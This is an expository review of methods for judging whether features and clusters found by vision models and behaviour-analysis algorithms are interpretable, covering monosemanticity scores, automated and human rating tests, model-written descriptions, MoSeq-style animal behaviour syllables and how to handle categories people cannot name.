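### The monosemanticity score

A feature is monosemantic if it responds to a single concept. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measure this with a second model, which serves as a yardstick for how similar two images are:

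MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ ÷ Σ aₙaₘ, summed over all pairs of images *n* and *m*

Here aₙ is how strongly image *n* activates the feature, rescaled so that the weakest activation in the collection is 0 and the strongest is 1. The similarity sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between the yardstick model's representations of the two images. A pair gets the most weight when both images activate the feature strongly.

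Suppose we use clips, and a feature has a strength of 1.0 for someone opening a jar, 0.8 for someone opening a bottle, 0.2 for a running dog and 0 for everything else:

| Pair | Weight (aₙaₘ) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Jar and bottle | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Jar and dog | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Bottle and dog | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The weighted similarities add up to 0.772 and the weights to 1.16, so the score is 0.67. If the dog activated the feature as strongly as the jar, the score would fall to 0.38.

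To compare the score with human judgment, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 strongest images for each of two neurons or features and asked which set looked more similar and focused on one thing. The majority of three raters agreed with the score in 82.8% of 1,000 comparisons, weighted so that small and large differences in score counted equally. Agreement was 56.6% when the scores differed by less than 0.1 and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8, so the score is little help in choosing between features with similar scores. The question raters answered was also close to what the formula measures. People can see that 16 images are alike without being able to recognise a new example or describe what the images share.

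Part of the advantage of SAE features over ordinary neurons may come from how the score is calculated. Pach and colleagues found that the neurons in CLIP's last layer scored 0.0135 on average when the image model DINOv2 was used to measure similarity, with a standard deviation of only 0.0002. The neurons are unlikely to have all been equally incoherent. An ordinary neuron has positive and negative values, so an image in the middle of its range gets a rescaled strength of about 0.5 rather than 0. Nearly every pair of images therefore counts towards the score, which is probably close to the average similarity of two random photographs. An SAE feature is zero for most images, so its score depends on a few examples.

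Very rare features can also get extreme scores. A feature that responds to only two images scores close to 1 if those images are nearly identical.

A low score doesn't distinguish a feature with two clear themes, such as dogs and cars, from one with no clear theme. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) separately measures how clear a feature's common theme is and whether it has several distinct themes.

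### Training a model to raise its score

Comparing every pair is slow, but Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, found a shortcut that gives exactly the same score. If hₙ is the yardstick's representation of image *n*, scaled to length 1, then:

Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ = ½(‖Σ aₙhₙ‖² − Σ aₙ²)

Σ aₙaₘ = ½[(Σ aₙ)² − Σ aₙ²]

The sums on the left are over pairs of images, and those on the right are over single images. In the example, the strengths add up to 2.0 and their squares to 1.68, so the second line gives ½(4 − 1.68), or 1.16, as before. For 65,536 images, using the sums on the right reduced the calculation time from about 25 minutes to 1.2 seconds.

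The score is now fast enough to use in training, and Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards higher scores. Without this term, one SAE feature responded most strongly to polar bears and ice, but also weakly to sports and food. With it, even the feature's weak responses were mostly to bears.

If a model has been trained to raise a score, a rise in that score is not independent evidence that people will understand the model's features. The researchers' other measure, purity, is more convincing because it depends on human labels. In the most successful case, purity rose from 0.152 to 0.723. A test with human raters would be stronger evidence than either measure.

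### VideoMAE, DINOv2 and the yardstick

Dokme and Vishwanath applied the monosemanticity score to SAE features from video. They first measured the similarity of clips in the representation space of the model under test. VideoMAE scored about 0.97 and DINOv2 between 0.32 and 0.37, which makes VideoMAE look far easier to understand. They then measured similarity with CLIP for both models:

| Backbone | Six SAE versions, own space | The same versions, CLIP |
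|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE | 0.969–0.974 | 0.675–0.681 |
| DINOv2 | 0.317–0.366 | 0.668–0.683 |

The gap disappeared even though the features and clips were the same. VideoMAE probably gives nearly all clips similar representations, so almost any group of clips looks coherent when coherence is measured with those representations.

Suppose another model gives the three pairs in the earlier example similarities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.96 instead of 0.90, 0.10 and 0.20. The feature now scores 0.98 instead of 0.67, even though the clips and their strengths are the same. The second model still ranks the two opening clips as most alike, but its similarities all fall within a small part of the scale.

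Dokme and Vishwanath conclude that researchers should use own-space scores only to compare features from the same backbone. They also point out that CLIP isn't a neutral measure and can miss the direction of a movement because it compares still images. A score of 0.68 for both models doesn't establish that they are equally interpretable.

It's also unclear whether a score of 0.68 is high. In the experiments by Pach and colleagues, measuring similarity with CLIP instead of DINOv2 raised the average score for ordinary neurons from about 0.01 to about 0.48. Clips from Something-Something v2 often show hands and tables, so random pairs of them may be even more alike than random photographs. Scoring random groups of clips would show how much of the 0.68 comes from the features.

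The features look less interpretable when judged against human labels. For the 50 features examined in each SAE, Dokme and Vishwanath counted how many of the eight top-activating clips shared the most common action label. The average was 1.36 for the standard SAE and 1.74 for the best version, and the minimum possible is 1. Few of these features correspond to a single labelled action, though some may respond to objects or surfaces that the action labels leave out.

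### Automating the choice between two images

Zimmermann and colleagues automated the test in which people choose which of two new images activates a neuron. Their program makes the choice by comparing images. Let E₊ be the nine strongly activating examples, E₋ the nine weakly activating ones, and s(q, E) the average similarity between a new image q and a set of examples. Then:

Δ(q) = s(q, E₊) − s(q, E₋)

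p = σ(α × [Δ(q₊) − Δ(q₋)])

The correct new image is q₊ and the other is q₋. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%, and α controls how quickly the probability rises. The neuron's score is the average of p over 20 questions. The paper gives α as 0.16. Because similarities lie between −1 and 1, p could never exceed 0.65 with that value, far below the scores the paper reports. Presumably the team divided by 0.16 instead of multiplying by it.

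The team used 5% of the rated neurons to set α, then compared the automatic scores with the human ratings from 2023. Across models, the correlation between the two was 0.98. For individual neurons, it was 0.80, close to the noise ceiling of 0.82.

The researchers also made predictions about neurons that nobody had rated. In each of two models, they chose the 42 neurons with the highest automatic scores and the 42 with the lowest, then tested them with 236 people. As predicted, people did best on the first group and worst on the second. The correlation was 0.85, although choosing neurons from the two extremes makes a high correlation more likely.

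The choice of similarity measure mattered much more for single neurons than for whole models. The main results used DreamSim, a measure trained to match human judgments of image similarity. With the older measures LPIPS and DISTS, the correlation for individual neurons fell to 0.50 and 0.70, but the correlation across models stayed at about 0.98. A score that ranks models well can therefore still be unreliable for deciding whether a single feature is understandable.

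The automated test shares a weakness of the human one. Suppose q₊ has a similarity of 0.3 to both sets of examples, while q₋ has a similarity of 0.3 to the strongly activating set and 0.7 to the weakly activating set. After dividing by 0.16, the program gives the correct answer a probability of 92%, even though q₊ is no closer to the strongly activating examples than to the others. The program reaches the answer by elimination, which is also how people could score above 50% with uninformative examples.

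In the largest comparison so far, Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units from 835 models. The average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and models that were better at naming objects tended to score lower (a correlation of about −0.5). Some of this pattern could arise because elimination is easier for some models than for others. With uninformative examples, people's scores for two models had differed by 6.4 percentage points, more than half of the 11-point range here.

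The two automatic scores can also lead to different conclusions. About 90% of features in an SAE as wide as CLIP's last layer had higher monosemanticity scores than the original neurons. Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic difference between original neurons and SAE features in an exploratory comparison using the automated two-image test. The studies used different models, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a reason not to rely on only one score.

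### Descriptions written by models

The 2020 method for describing clusters could only choose among existing captions, but newer methods use a model to write a description. Usually, a vision-language model is given some top-activating images, describes what they have in common, and then uses the description to identify new examples.

*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows the model up to five top examples, each an image with text, and asks for one sentence. It then tests the sentence on held-out examples and random alternatives. The result is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of chosen examples that are correct) and recall (the share of correct examples that are chosen):

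F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In early results, adding heatmaps of the model's attention typically raised F1 by about 0.2, presumably because they help the model ignore the rest of the picture.

F1 also needs a baseline, because a judge that accepts every clip scores 0.67 when half the clips activate the feature (precision is 0.5 and recall is 1). A vague description can score even higher when the clips that don't activate the feature are easy to reject, as in the tests with people.

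*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) scores descriptions of features by ranking them. The medical model MedGemma describes a feature from five of its top 20 images, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. In a separate call, it ranks the correct description against four descriptions of other features, so guessing would give an average rank of 3. Using varied images makes the description less likely to fit only one kind of example. But the model also receives information about each image, such as the body part and the patient's demographics, so a description may partly reflect that text.

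The judge may also succeed without using the description properly. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) is about such structural shortcuts in evaluation data. A simple control is to repeat the test with a description of an unrelated feature. If the score hardly changes, the description wasn't responsible for it.

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, instead give a vision-language model an empty image, artificially activate one SAE feature and ask the model to describe the image. This keeps objects that happen to appear together in the feature's top-activating images from distorting the description. The descriptions improved with larger language models, and a hybrid method that also used the top-activating images gave the best results.

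Pach and colleagues ran a related experiment with LLaVA, another vision-language model. They showed it a white image, turned up one feature at a time and asked for a one-word answer. Turning up a feature raised the average similarity between the answer and that feature's top images from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, photographs scored 0.283 with their correct labels and 0.185 with random ones. It is unclear how well the method would work for movement, because a blank clip contains nothing that could move.

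Studies that check AI raters against people are still small. For *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite rated images generated to illustrate 100 random SAE features. Without being told which method had produced the images, they described what each set of four had in common and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4. All six gave the highest scores to the same method out of three. This is encouraging for using AI raters to compare methods, but raters can agree on the best method and still disagree about many individual features.

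### When a model judges another model

An automatic judge can rate a category as human-like merely because it groups things in the same way as the model under test. In the VideoMAE example, the model was effectively judging itself. Using a different model as the judge helps, but that model may have learned from similar data and miss the same distinctions. Suppose a feature responds only when someone opens a drawer slowly. One model might describe it as "opening a drawer", and another might find that the description fits all the clips, even though it leaves out the speed.

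Judge models trained on captions may also give higher scores to categories that people usually put into words. For example, a category based on an unfamiliar rhythm could get a low score even if people could learn it from ten examples.

Errors about movement matter particularly for video. *V-JEPA-LM* reports that a simple classifier could identify speed from V-JEPA's frozen representations with 87% accuracy, while a video-language model answered questions about the same items at chance level. The paper attributes this gap to training on captions and questions that mention only a few properties of each clip. Changing the training improved results on speed questions from natural benchmarks by 38 percentage points, so the weakness can be reduced. But a judge should pass a test on speed, direction and order before anyone trusts it with categories that depend on them.

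Human annotations partly avoid this circularity. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) matches SAE features to concepts that people have labelled, then checks each match with pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute. For example, a feature matched to "red wing" should change when only the wing's colour changes.

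Klotz and colleagues found that making an SAE larger can weaken this response, and that moderate sizes worked best. Pach and colleagues, by contrast, got their highest monosemanticity scores from the largest SAEs they tested. A large SAE may contain a few extremely consistent features while many others match human concepts less well. For video, the pairs could be clips that differ only in direction or speed. This method can't detect a sensible category that nobody has labelled, so it doesn't fully replace human raters.

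### Calibrating a score against people

A practical compromise is to have people rate a sample of categories and use the results to decide where the automatic score is good enough:

1. Divide the categories into kinds, such as objects, scenes and movements. If a category has no name, editing its clips can show which kind it is.
2. Draw a random sample from each kind, covering low and high automatic scores. Give people and the automatic judge the same questions, and include some random groups of clips to find the chance level for both.
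3. For each kind, calculate the correlation between the two scores and the bias, which is the average automatic score minus the average human score.
4. Check the results on new categories, as Zimmermann and colleagues did with new neurons.
5. Use the automatic score only where it passed this check, and return doubtful categories to people.

Suppose people rate 40 object categories and 40 movement categories, with 60 answers for each category. Both scores have a standard deviation of 10 points within each kind:

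| Kind | Human average | Automatic average | Bias | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 85% | 87% | +2 | 0.80 |
| Movements | 70% | 55% | −15 | 0.10 |

The correlation across all 80 categories, regardless of kind, is 0.70, but this comes largely from the difference between objects and movements. The score barely predicts which movement categories people understand. Adding 15 points to every movement score would correct the average but not the ranking.

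Noise in the human ratings can't explain the low correlation of 0.10. With 60 answers and an average of 70%, chance variation accounts for about 35% of the variance in the human scores, so the highest correlation we could expect is the square root of the remaining 65%, or 0.81. With 40 categories, the measured correlation is compatible with true values from about −0.22 to 0.40, so people should rate these movement categories.

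Even with a correlation of 0.80, many object categories still need human raters, because the typical error in predicting a category's human score is 6 points. Suppose a category passes if people score at least 75%. To keep the risk of a wrong decision below about 2.5%, we can accept only categories with a predicted score above 87% and reject only those below 63%. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 60% of the object categories fall between these limits and need human raters. Narrowing the limits to 69% and 81% reduces that share to 29%, but about one in six decisions close to the limits would be wrong.

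It also helps to have people review any category on which two different judges disagree, along with a small random sample of the categories the score accepted. Without the random sample, nobody would notice a mistake that all the judges share. The score needs to be recalibrated whenever the backbone, the judge or the kind of footage changes. For example, a score that works for kitchen videos may fail on animals filmed from above.

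## Applying the tests to animal behaviour found in video

Neuroscientists already use categories of behaviour found by algorithms, mostly in mice and rats. An algorithm divides hours of recordings into short movements, and researchers compare how often treated and untreated animals make each one. Von Ziegler, Sturman and Bohacek (2020), in *Big behavior*, cite an estimate that labelling every frame of a one-hour video by hand with high confidence takes 22 person-hours. But the algorithm's categories have no names, so researchers still have to work out what each one is.

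### How MoSeq finds syllables

MoSeq (Motion Sequencing) divides an animal's movement into short recurring units called syllables. The original version used depth-camera video. Its successor, keypoint-MoSeq, uses keypoints, which are body parts, such as the nose and the base of the tail, that other software has tracked through a video. Takahashi and Azechi (2026) warn in *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Animal Tracking for Behavioral Analysis* that this tracking is often least reliable when animals touch or hide one another, which is also when the most interesting social behaviour happens.

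Both versions use an autoregressive hidden Markov model. It predicts each pose from the poses just before it, and every syllable has its own rule for making the prediction. In the simplest form, the rule for syllable *k* is:

xₜ = Aₖxₜ₋₁ + bₖ + noise

Here xₜ is a list of numbers describing the pose in frame *t*, and Aₖ and bₖ define the rule. The algorithm estimates the rules and assigns one to each frame.

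Suppose we measure only the height of a mouse's nose, and it is 3, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 6 cm in successive frames. Two rules explain the whole sequence: "stay at the same height" and "rise by 1 cm". The model therefore divides it into three parts, and someone who watches the middle part might name that syllable "rearing up".

Real recordings are noisier. If the nose then moves from 6 to 6.6 cm, the model could treat this as a wobble or as a brief return to the rising syllable. A setting called stickiness controls how strongly the model is biased towards staying in the same syllable. If the chance of staying is 90% per frame, a syllable in a 30-frame-per-second video would last a third of a second on average. At 95%, it would last twice as long. The result therefore depends on the researcher's choice of stickiness as well as on the recordings.

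Researchers usually name syllables by watching examples. Von Ziegler and colleagues report that observers of MoSeq's syllables recognised movements such as "walk", "pause" and "low rear". If observers know that all the examples come from one syllable, they may find a theme that isn't there, a problem that blind labelling avoids.

### Blind labelling in the DISSeCT study

*DISSeCT* (Fayat, Sarraudy and colleagues, 2025) used blind labelling to check categories of rat behaviour. The clusters came from motion-sensor data, and only the labeller used video. Head-mounted sensors on four rats measured acceleration and rotation 300 times per second. The software split more than eight hours of recordings into 44,322 segments wherever the character of the signal changed, then grouped these into 48 clusters.

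For each cluster, an observer watched video of the 100 segments that fitted it best. The observer sorted each segment into one of six categories (orienting, rearing, grooming, locomoting, idle or other) and described it in their own words, without knowing which cluster it came from. Three scattered clusters had no clear category. All the others had a purity of at least 0.5, and about two-thirds were above 0.8.

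Orienting and rearing clusters together contain about 60% of the segments, so the more common of the two must cover at least 30%, and a random group of snippets would probably have a purity of 0.3 or more. Compared with that, a score of 0.5 is only a modest success, though 0.8 is a good one. The choice of snippets also raised the scores. Purity tended to fall when the observer labelled randomly chosen snippets instead, although it stayed about the same for 19 of the 45 remaining clusters.

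Fayat and colleagues also filmed the rats with five cameras, ran keypoint-MoSeq on the tracked body parts and had its more common syllables labelled in the same way. Nearly all of these syllables had a clear category, and with random snippets their purity fell less than that of DISSeCT's clusters. This makes sense because keypoints describe the whole body, not just the head. For example, a rat may move its head the same way when lifting it as when starting to rear, so that only the front paws show the difference.

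The study doesn't show how well raters agree, since there was only one observer. It also can't show whether people could tell neighbouring clusters apart, because fourteen clusters counted as grooming and the observer only had to recognise grooming to label a snippet from any of them correctly. The free descriptions were more informative. In six of the grooming clusters, more than 85% of the snippets had the same description, but three of those six shared the description "body licking". Researchers could test whether people can see why DISSeCT separated these three by running a coherence test on one of them and taking the wrong answers from another.

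### Matches with human labels in other studies

Social behaviour gives less consistent results. In *Learning When Visual Context Matters for Mouse Behavior Analysis*, Li, Ke and colleagues (2026) combined keypoints with representations from a video model to cluster recordings of three mice filmed from above. They compared the clusters with existing human labels for four behaviours. The last column of the table shows how well a classifier trained on those labels did with the same kinds of input.

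| Most common behaviour | Clusters | Purity | F1 of the trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huddling | 30 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Chasing | 8 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Oral contact | 9 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Oral-genital contact | 1 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The result for huddling is less impressive than it looks, because a random cluster would have a purity of about 0.5. In another experiment in the paper, a cruder grouping method assigned everything to huddling, and its score implies that huddling makes up about half of the labelled frames. Oral contact is rarer and wouldn't be the most common label in a random cluster, so a purity of 0.49 is a better result for oral contact than it would be for huddling.

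The classifier helps to explain the low scores. It recognised oral contact well, so the information was available, but the clusters didn't separate that behaviour cleanly from others. The classifier did poorly on oral-genital contact, even after training on human labels. That behaviour may be hard to see from above, the labels may be inconsistent, or there may be too few examples. We can't tell which from the 0.43, because this row has only one cluster.

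Li and colleagues also tested keypoint-MoSeq by giving each syllable the human label that was most common among its training frames. The average F1 was 0.65 for recordings of one mouse, 0.45 for pairs and 0.44 for groups of three. Their own method scored 0.66, 0.56 and 0.54. For pairs, clusters of measurements that people had designed for two-mouse recordings matched the human labels better than either method, with an F1 of 0.70. This isn't surprising, because people had already built their idea of what matters into those measurements.

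Some behaviour fits more than one category at once. A mouse can sniff while it walks, and it turns to groom its side. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes each moment as a mixture of 64 movement patterns, or motifs, whose weights change smoothly over time. In one example, keypoint-MoSeq put turning and grooming in the same category, or syllable, but their motif weights differed.

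To compare the motifs with human categories, the team trained a small neural network to predict human labels from the weights. It was more accurate than networks trained the same way on the output of keypoint-MoSeq and two other methods. But the network could combine all 64 weights, so its accuracy doesn't show that any one motif matches a human category.

The same method matched human categories much more directly when the movements were simpler. Wang and colleagues applied it to monkeys' drawing strokes, recorded as positions on a touchscreen, and grouped the strokes into 19 clusters. After they paired clusters with the predefined stroke types, 89.8% of the strokes were in a cluster paired with their own type, compared with 14.7% by chance. The monkeys had practised these strokes separately, which probably made them unusually easy to sort.

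### How much experts differ

Low purity may partly reflect disagreement between people. According to von Ziegler and colleagues, well-known problems in studies of animal behaviour include bias, large differences between raters, and drift in a rater's standards over time. They also discuss an automatic classifier from 2010 whose disagreements with a person resembled those between two people, so some of its apparent errors may have been cases on which people would also disagree.

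We don't know how large this problem is for the clusters described here. DISSeCT had one observer, and Li and colleagues used the labels that came with the recordings. Neither study had a second group of experts label the same footage, so we can't say what purity a perfect set of clusters would reach. That maximum could also differ between behaviours. Experts will probably agree more often on whether mice are huddling than on the exact frame in which a chase begins.

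It would be better to keep examples on which raters disagree and report agreement separately for each behaviour. Leaving those examples out would raise the scores but, as von Ziegler and colleagues point out, it would remove the difficult cases. Having an expert rate the same snippets again a few weeks later would show how much that expert's standards drift.

### Naming segments with language models

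Ke, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorVLM*, automate the naming as well. Their system works in three steps:

1. A clustering algorithm sorts each mouse's behaviour into ten clusters, which divides the recording into clips of about one to five seconds. These are deliberately short, so that the system doesn't miss a change in behaviour.
2. A vision-language model watches each clip, gives it a short label and describes the mouse's posture, movement and contact with other mice.
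3. A language model reads the descriptions, merges neighbouring clips that seem to show the same behaviour, and writes a final label and description. It never receives the video.

The system turned one 60-second video of three mice into an easy-to-read timeline for each mouse, with entries such as "chase", "feeding" and "huddles". Ke and colleagues demonstrate the behaviour system on only this video. They judged that the boundaries between entries matched visible changes, but they report no test with independent raters and no score against the human labels that already existed for the recordings. The paper's only accuracy figures are for a separate system that locates body parts.

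The three timelines also contradict one another. Between 23.1 and 25.5 seconds, mouse A2's timeline shows mouse A0 touching A2's rear with its nose, while A0's own timeline shows it huddling and then exploring. Later, mouse A1 supposedly chases A0 until 41.3 seconds, although A0 has been almost motionless since 39.5. Some of these conflicts may come from slightly misplaced boundaries. A program could easily check thousands of videos for such contradictions before people watch any of them.

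The merging step can also hide new behaviour. It groups clips by the meaning of their descriptions, so two movements that the vision-language model describes in the same words are likely to end up together in the final timeline, even if the original clusters separated them for a good reason. Researchers should therefore keep the original cluster numbers alongside the names.

### Discoveries or products of the settings?

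One view is that syllables show behaviour that human categories miss. People may be unable to see some movements, just as they can't hear ultrasound, and a broad label such as "locomotion" can cover several different activities.

In DISSeCT, the observer labelled three clusters as locomotion, but one of them had a distinctive rhythm of about ten head movements per second. Rats sniff at close to this rate when they follow a scent, and the videos showed the animals moving slowly with their noses near the floor. The cluster was therefore a kind of exploration that the six categories didn't include. Researchers could name it once they had looked at the sensor data, so a category without an obvious name may only need closer study.

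On the opposing view, syllables depend too much on the algorithm's settings to count as discoveries. Fayat and colleagues adjusted keypoint-MoSeq until its median syllable lasted 367 milliseconds, in line with earlier studies, and set DISSeCT's segments to a similar length. The similar durations are therefore not independent evidence that behaviour has a natural unit of about a third of a second. According to von Ziegler and colleagues, the number of syllables also grows with the amount of data, and the original MoSeq was sensitive to the size and shape of the mouse.

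Different methods also divide the same behaviour differently. DISSeCT and keypoint-MoSeq agreed only weakly on the same rats, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.19. Part of the disagreement comes from how finely each method divides a behaviour, and they broadly agreed on idleness, grooming and rearing. But keypoint-MoSeq had no separate syllables for scratching or for the rapid "wet dog" shake, perhaps because its video had 30 frames per second, while DISSeCT's sensor took 300 measurements per second.

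The evidence fits a position between these two views. Some recurring movements are real enough for different methods to find them, but their exact boundaries and the number of syllables depend heavily on the settings. It is therefore much safer to claim that rats sniff in a particular rhythm while exploring than that they have 48 kinds of behaviour.

### Evidence for a category without a name

Even if nobody can describe a syllable, researchers can check whether it is related to something outside the algorithm, such as the effects of a drug. Fayat and colleagues studied 12 mice with damage on one side of the brain that mimics Parkinson's disease, and four control mice. They first built 33 clusters from the healthy animals' movements. Before treatment, the damaged mice spent more time than the controls in two clusters, one for immobility and one for slow exploration with turns towards the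 damaged side. After receiving levodopa, a drug for Parkinson's disease, the damaged mice shifted to five clusters, all with movements towards the undamaged side.

The drug clearly affected the clusters, but counting turns would have revealed the main effect. The treated mice turned about 17 times per minute, and the more they turned, the less their behaviour resembled that of healthy mice (a correlation of −0.89). Researchers should therefore check whether an unnamed syllable still distinguishes treated from untreated animals after they account for speed, turning and overall activity.

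In one cluster of upward head movements, the mice's heads tilted slightly towards the damaged side before treatment and towards the other side afterwards. The mice made these movements about as often after treatment as before, so counting how often each cluster occurs would not have revealed the change.

Testing many clusters also produces false positives. If a drug had no effect and the 33 clusters were independent, the usual 5% threshold would still give at least one apparent effect 82% of the time. Researchers can use a stricter threshold, or choose the promising clusters in one group of animals and test only those in another.

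Neural evidence can help too. Von Ziegler and colleagues report that unsupervised methods have found fine subtypes of grooming, and that intervening in particular brain circuits selectively affects some of them. This would be hard to explain if the subtypes were arbitrary. Recordings of brain activity are weaker evidence, because activity that accompanies a syllable may only reflect how fast the animal is moving. A useful control is to shift the syllable boundaries by random amounts. If the shifted segments predict brain activity equally well, the original boundaries aren't special. Wang and colleagues suggest looking for neural activity that corresponds to their motifs, but haven't tested this yet.

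Researchers should also check whether the syllable appears again when they repeat the analysis with a different random seed or with other animals. In tests by Li and colleagues, Keypoint-MoSeq's F1 varied little over five runs, with standard deviations between 0.02 and 0.04, but two runs could reach the same F1 with quite different syllables. Comparing the runs directly, for example with the adjusted Rand index, would show whether they grouped the same frames together. For a single syllable, it's more informative to find its closest match in each other run and measure how many frames the two share.

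Even a stable category may have little to do with behaviour. One pattern that Li and colleagues' model learned seemed to depend on where a mouse was, such as in a corner, rather than on what it was doing. An algorithm could find that pattern in every run, so researchers should also test whether it still appears in a cage with a different layout.

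## Deciding what to do with a category people cannot name

A category that people cannot name may still be meaningful. For example, the V-JEPA 2 features that Tjitrahardja called ambiguous may or may not respond to something real. Researchers need to find out which, because they can discard a meaningless category, but a real one may affect the model's decisions.

### Six possible diagnoses

It makes sense to start with the checks that need no raters:

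| Test result | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| The category doesn't reappear with a different random seed, and people recognise its members no better than members of a random group | Incoherent |
| The category follows one camera or video format, and breaks up when all clips have the same format | Recording artefact |
| It reappears and no artefact explains it, but people score at chance even against random alternatives | Rests on something people don't perceive |
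| People recognise members against random alternatives but not against the nearest cluster | Finer than people distinguish |
| People recognise members from examples, but their descriptions don't help anyone else | Coherent, but has no word |
| People agree on a name and feel sure of it, but the name fails against hard alternatives or edited clips | Named confidently and wrongly |

Researchers should check for artefacts before running the tests with raters, because people can learn to recognise an artefact. If every clip in a cluster is slightly blurred, raters may score 95% and researchers may conclude that the cluster is good.

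When a cluster seems too fine, researchers should also check whether the border between it and its neighbour moves from run to run. If it does, the algorithm has probably split one category arbitrarily; otherwise, the model is probably responding to a real difference that people miss.

The best-documented category that people couldn't see is sex in retinal photographs. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a network that told male from female eyes with 86.5% accuracy, although clinicians knew of no distinct differences between them. The researchers knew the right answer for every photograph, but an unnamed video cluster has no right answer to check against, so the evidence that it is real has to come from repeated runs, other models or outside measurements.

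### One cluster from start to finish

Suppose a model sorts 10,000 kitchen clips into clusters, and one of them, cluster 57, contains 120 clips. Nobody has named it.

The researchers first repeat the clustering with a new random seed. The closest match to cluster 57 in the new run has 130 clips, and the two clusters share 110. Together they contain 140 different clips, so the overlap is 110 ÷ 140, or 79%, which makes cluster 57 stable enough to investigate.

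Next the researchers look for artefacts. One camera filmed 31% of the cluster and 28% of the whole collection, so the camera doesn't explain the cluster. When they convert all the clips to the same frame rate and compression, 112 of the 120 stay in the cluster.

Then they show raters ten examples and ask which of two new clips belongs. Raters also see groups of random clips, for which they get 32 of 60 answers right (53%). For cluster 57 they do much better, as the first two rows of this table show:

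| What raters saw | Wrong option came from | Correct answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples | A random cluster | 54 of 60 (90%) | 79–96% |
| Ten examples | The nearest cluster | 46 of 60 (77%) | 64–87% |
| The word "stirring" | The nearest cluster | 31 of 60 (52%) | 38–65% |
| "A circling movement that slows to a stop" | The nearest cluster | 44 of 60 (73%) | 60–84% |

Ten other people watch the examples and name the cluster. Eight of them write "stirring", with an average confidence of 4.4 out of 5. But people who see only the word "stirring" do no better than chance at telling this cluster from the nearest one, which also contains a lot of stirring, so the examples must show something that the name leaves out.

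To find out what the clips have in common, the researchers play them backwards. Only 24 of the 120 stay in the cluster, though they all still show stirring. Most clips from the nearest cluster stay in theirs when reversed, so the strangeness of reversed video is an unlikely cause. The researchers then adjust the playback so that the hand moves at a constant speed, and only 30 clips stay. The model seems to be responding to the way the movement slows down. With a new description that mentions this slowing, new raters score 73% on new clips, nearly as high as with the examples.

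So the cluster is coherent, but the raters' first name for it was wrong. English has a phrase for it but no single word. If the phrase had not fit either, the researchers could still have used the examples to show what the category contains.

### Options and their costs

Discarding a category is the easiest option, and it is the right one for an incoherent cluster. But a category left out of a report is still in the model. If hiding the category changes the model's answers, researchers should keep it on the list as "unexplained".

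Extracting the categories again, with a different number of clusters or another seed, can help when the first attempt was poor. But researchers may be tempted to repeat this until a meaningless cluster passes the test with raters by luck, so they should report how many attempts they made and use new clips to retest any cluster that passes. If a category reflects a recording artefact, a new extraction will probably find the same artefact unless someone fixes the footage first.

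Merging two clusters gives people a category they can recognise but hides a distinction that the model may use. A sensible compromise is to use the merged category in explanations and keep the original cluster numbers in the records. Splitting is useful when one cluster has two clear themes, such as pouring and wiping, but it doubles the amount of testing because each half needs its own tests.

Researchers can also leave a category unnamed and show examples of it instead. Colin and colleagues did this in their study of image features. They told participants that the "visual element" might not be the main object, and that the AI would never describe it in words. Showing only examples avoids a misleading name, but examples take time to watch and are awkward to discuss or search for. Watching ten eight-second clips for each of 50 unnamed categories once takes about 67 minutes.

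Restricting the model to human concepts avoids the problem but lowers accuracy. In the TraCE experiments, concepts written in language lowered accuracy more than unnamed motion concepts did, so requiring a name for every concept can reduce accuracy more than requiring that people can see what each concept is.

The remaining option is to train the model toward human similarity judgments, as Garcia and Isik did with little loss of accuracy. This takes tens of thousands of human choices and produces a different model. The new model's categories may be easier to understand, but they can't explain a decision the old model has already made.

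### The argument for new words

If a category is real and people will need to refer to it often, they could coin a word for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue for this as a general strategy. They start from the premise that people and machines categorize the world differently. Some machine concepts have no human counterpart, and even those that seem familiar probably differ from ours.

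Hewitt and colleagues give the "sentiment neuron" as an example of a misleading familiar name. This single unit in a language model tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Calling it "sentiment" suggests that the model has the human concept. They would write "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that the model's concept overlaps with the human one but probably differs in ways nobody has worked out yet.

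They also think that words encourage a useful level of detail. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would hardly ever come up, while a word like "thing" applies to so much that it conveys very little. Words that stay in use, such as "doomscroll", fall in between. Unlike a paragraph of explanation, a word can also combine with others, as "house" does in "houseboat".

Hewitt and colleagues argue that systems better than people at a task will probably widen the gap between human and model concepts. They are replying to the objection that bigger models will come to share our concepts, which would close the gap without new words. A study of a chess model that plays at grandmaster level gives their reply some support (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*). The model's early layers encoded human concepts,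 such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, accuracy dropped to between 50% and 65%. This evidence is only suggestive, because the deeper layers may still contain the same concepts in a form that is harder to read off.

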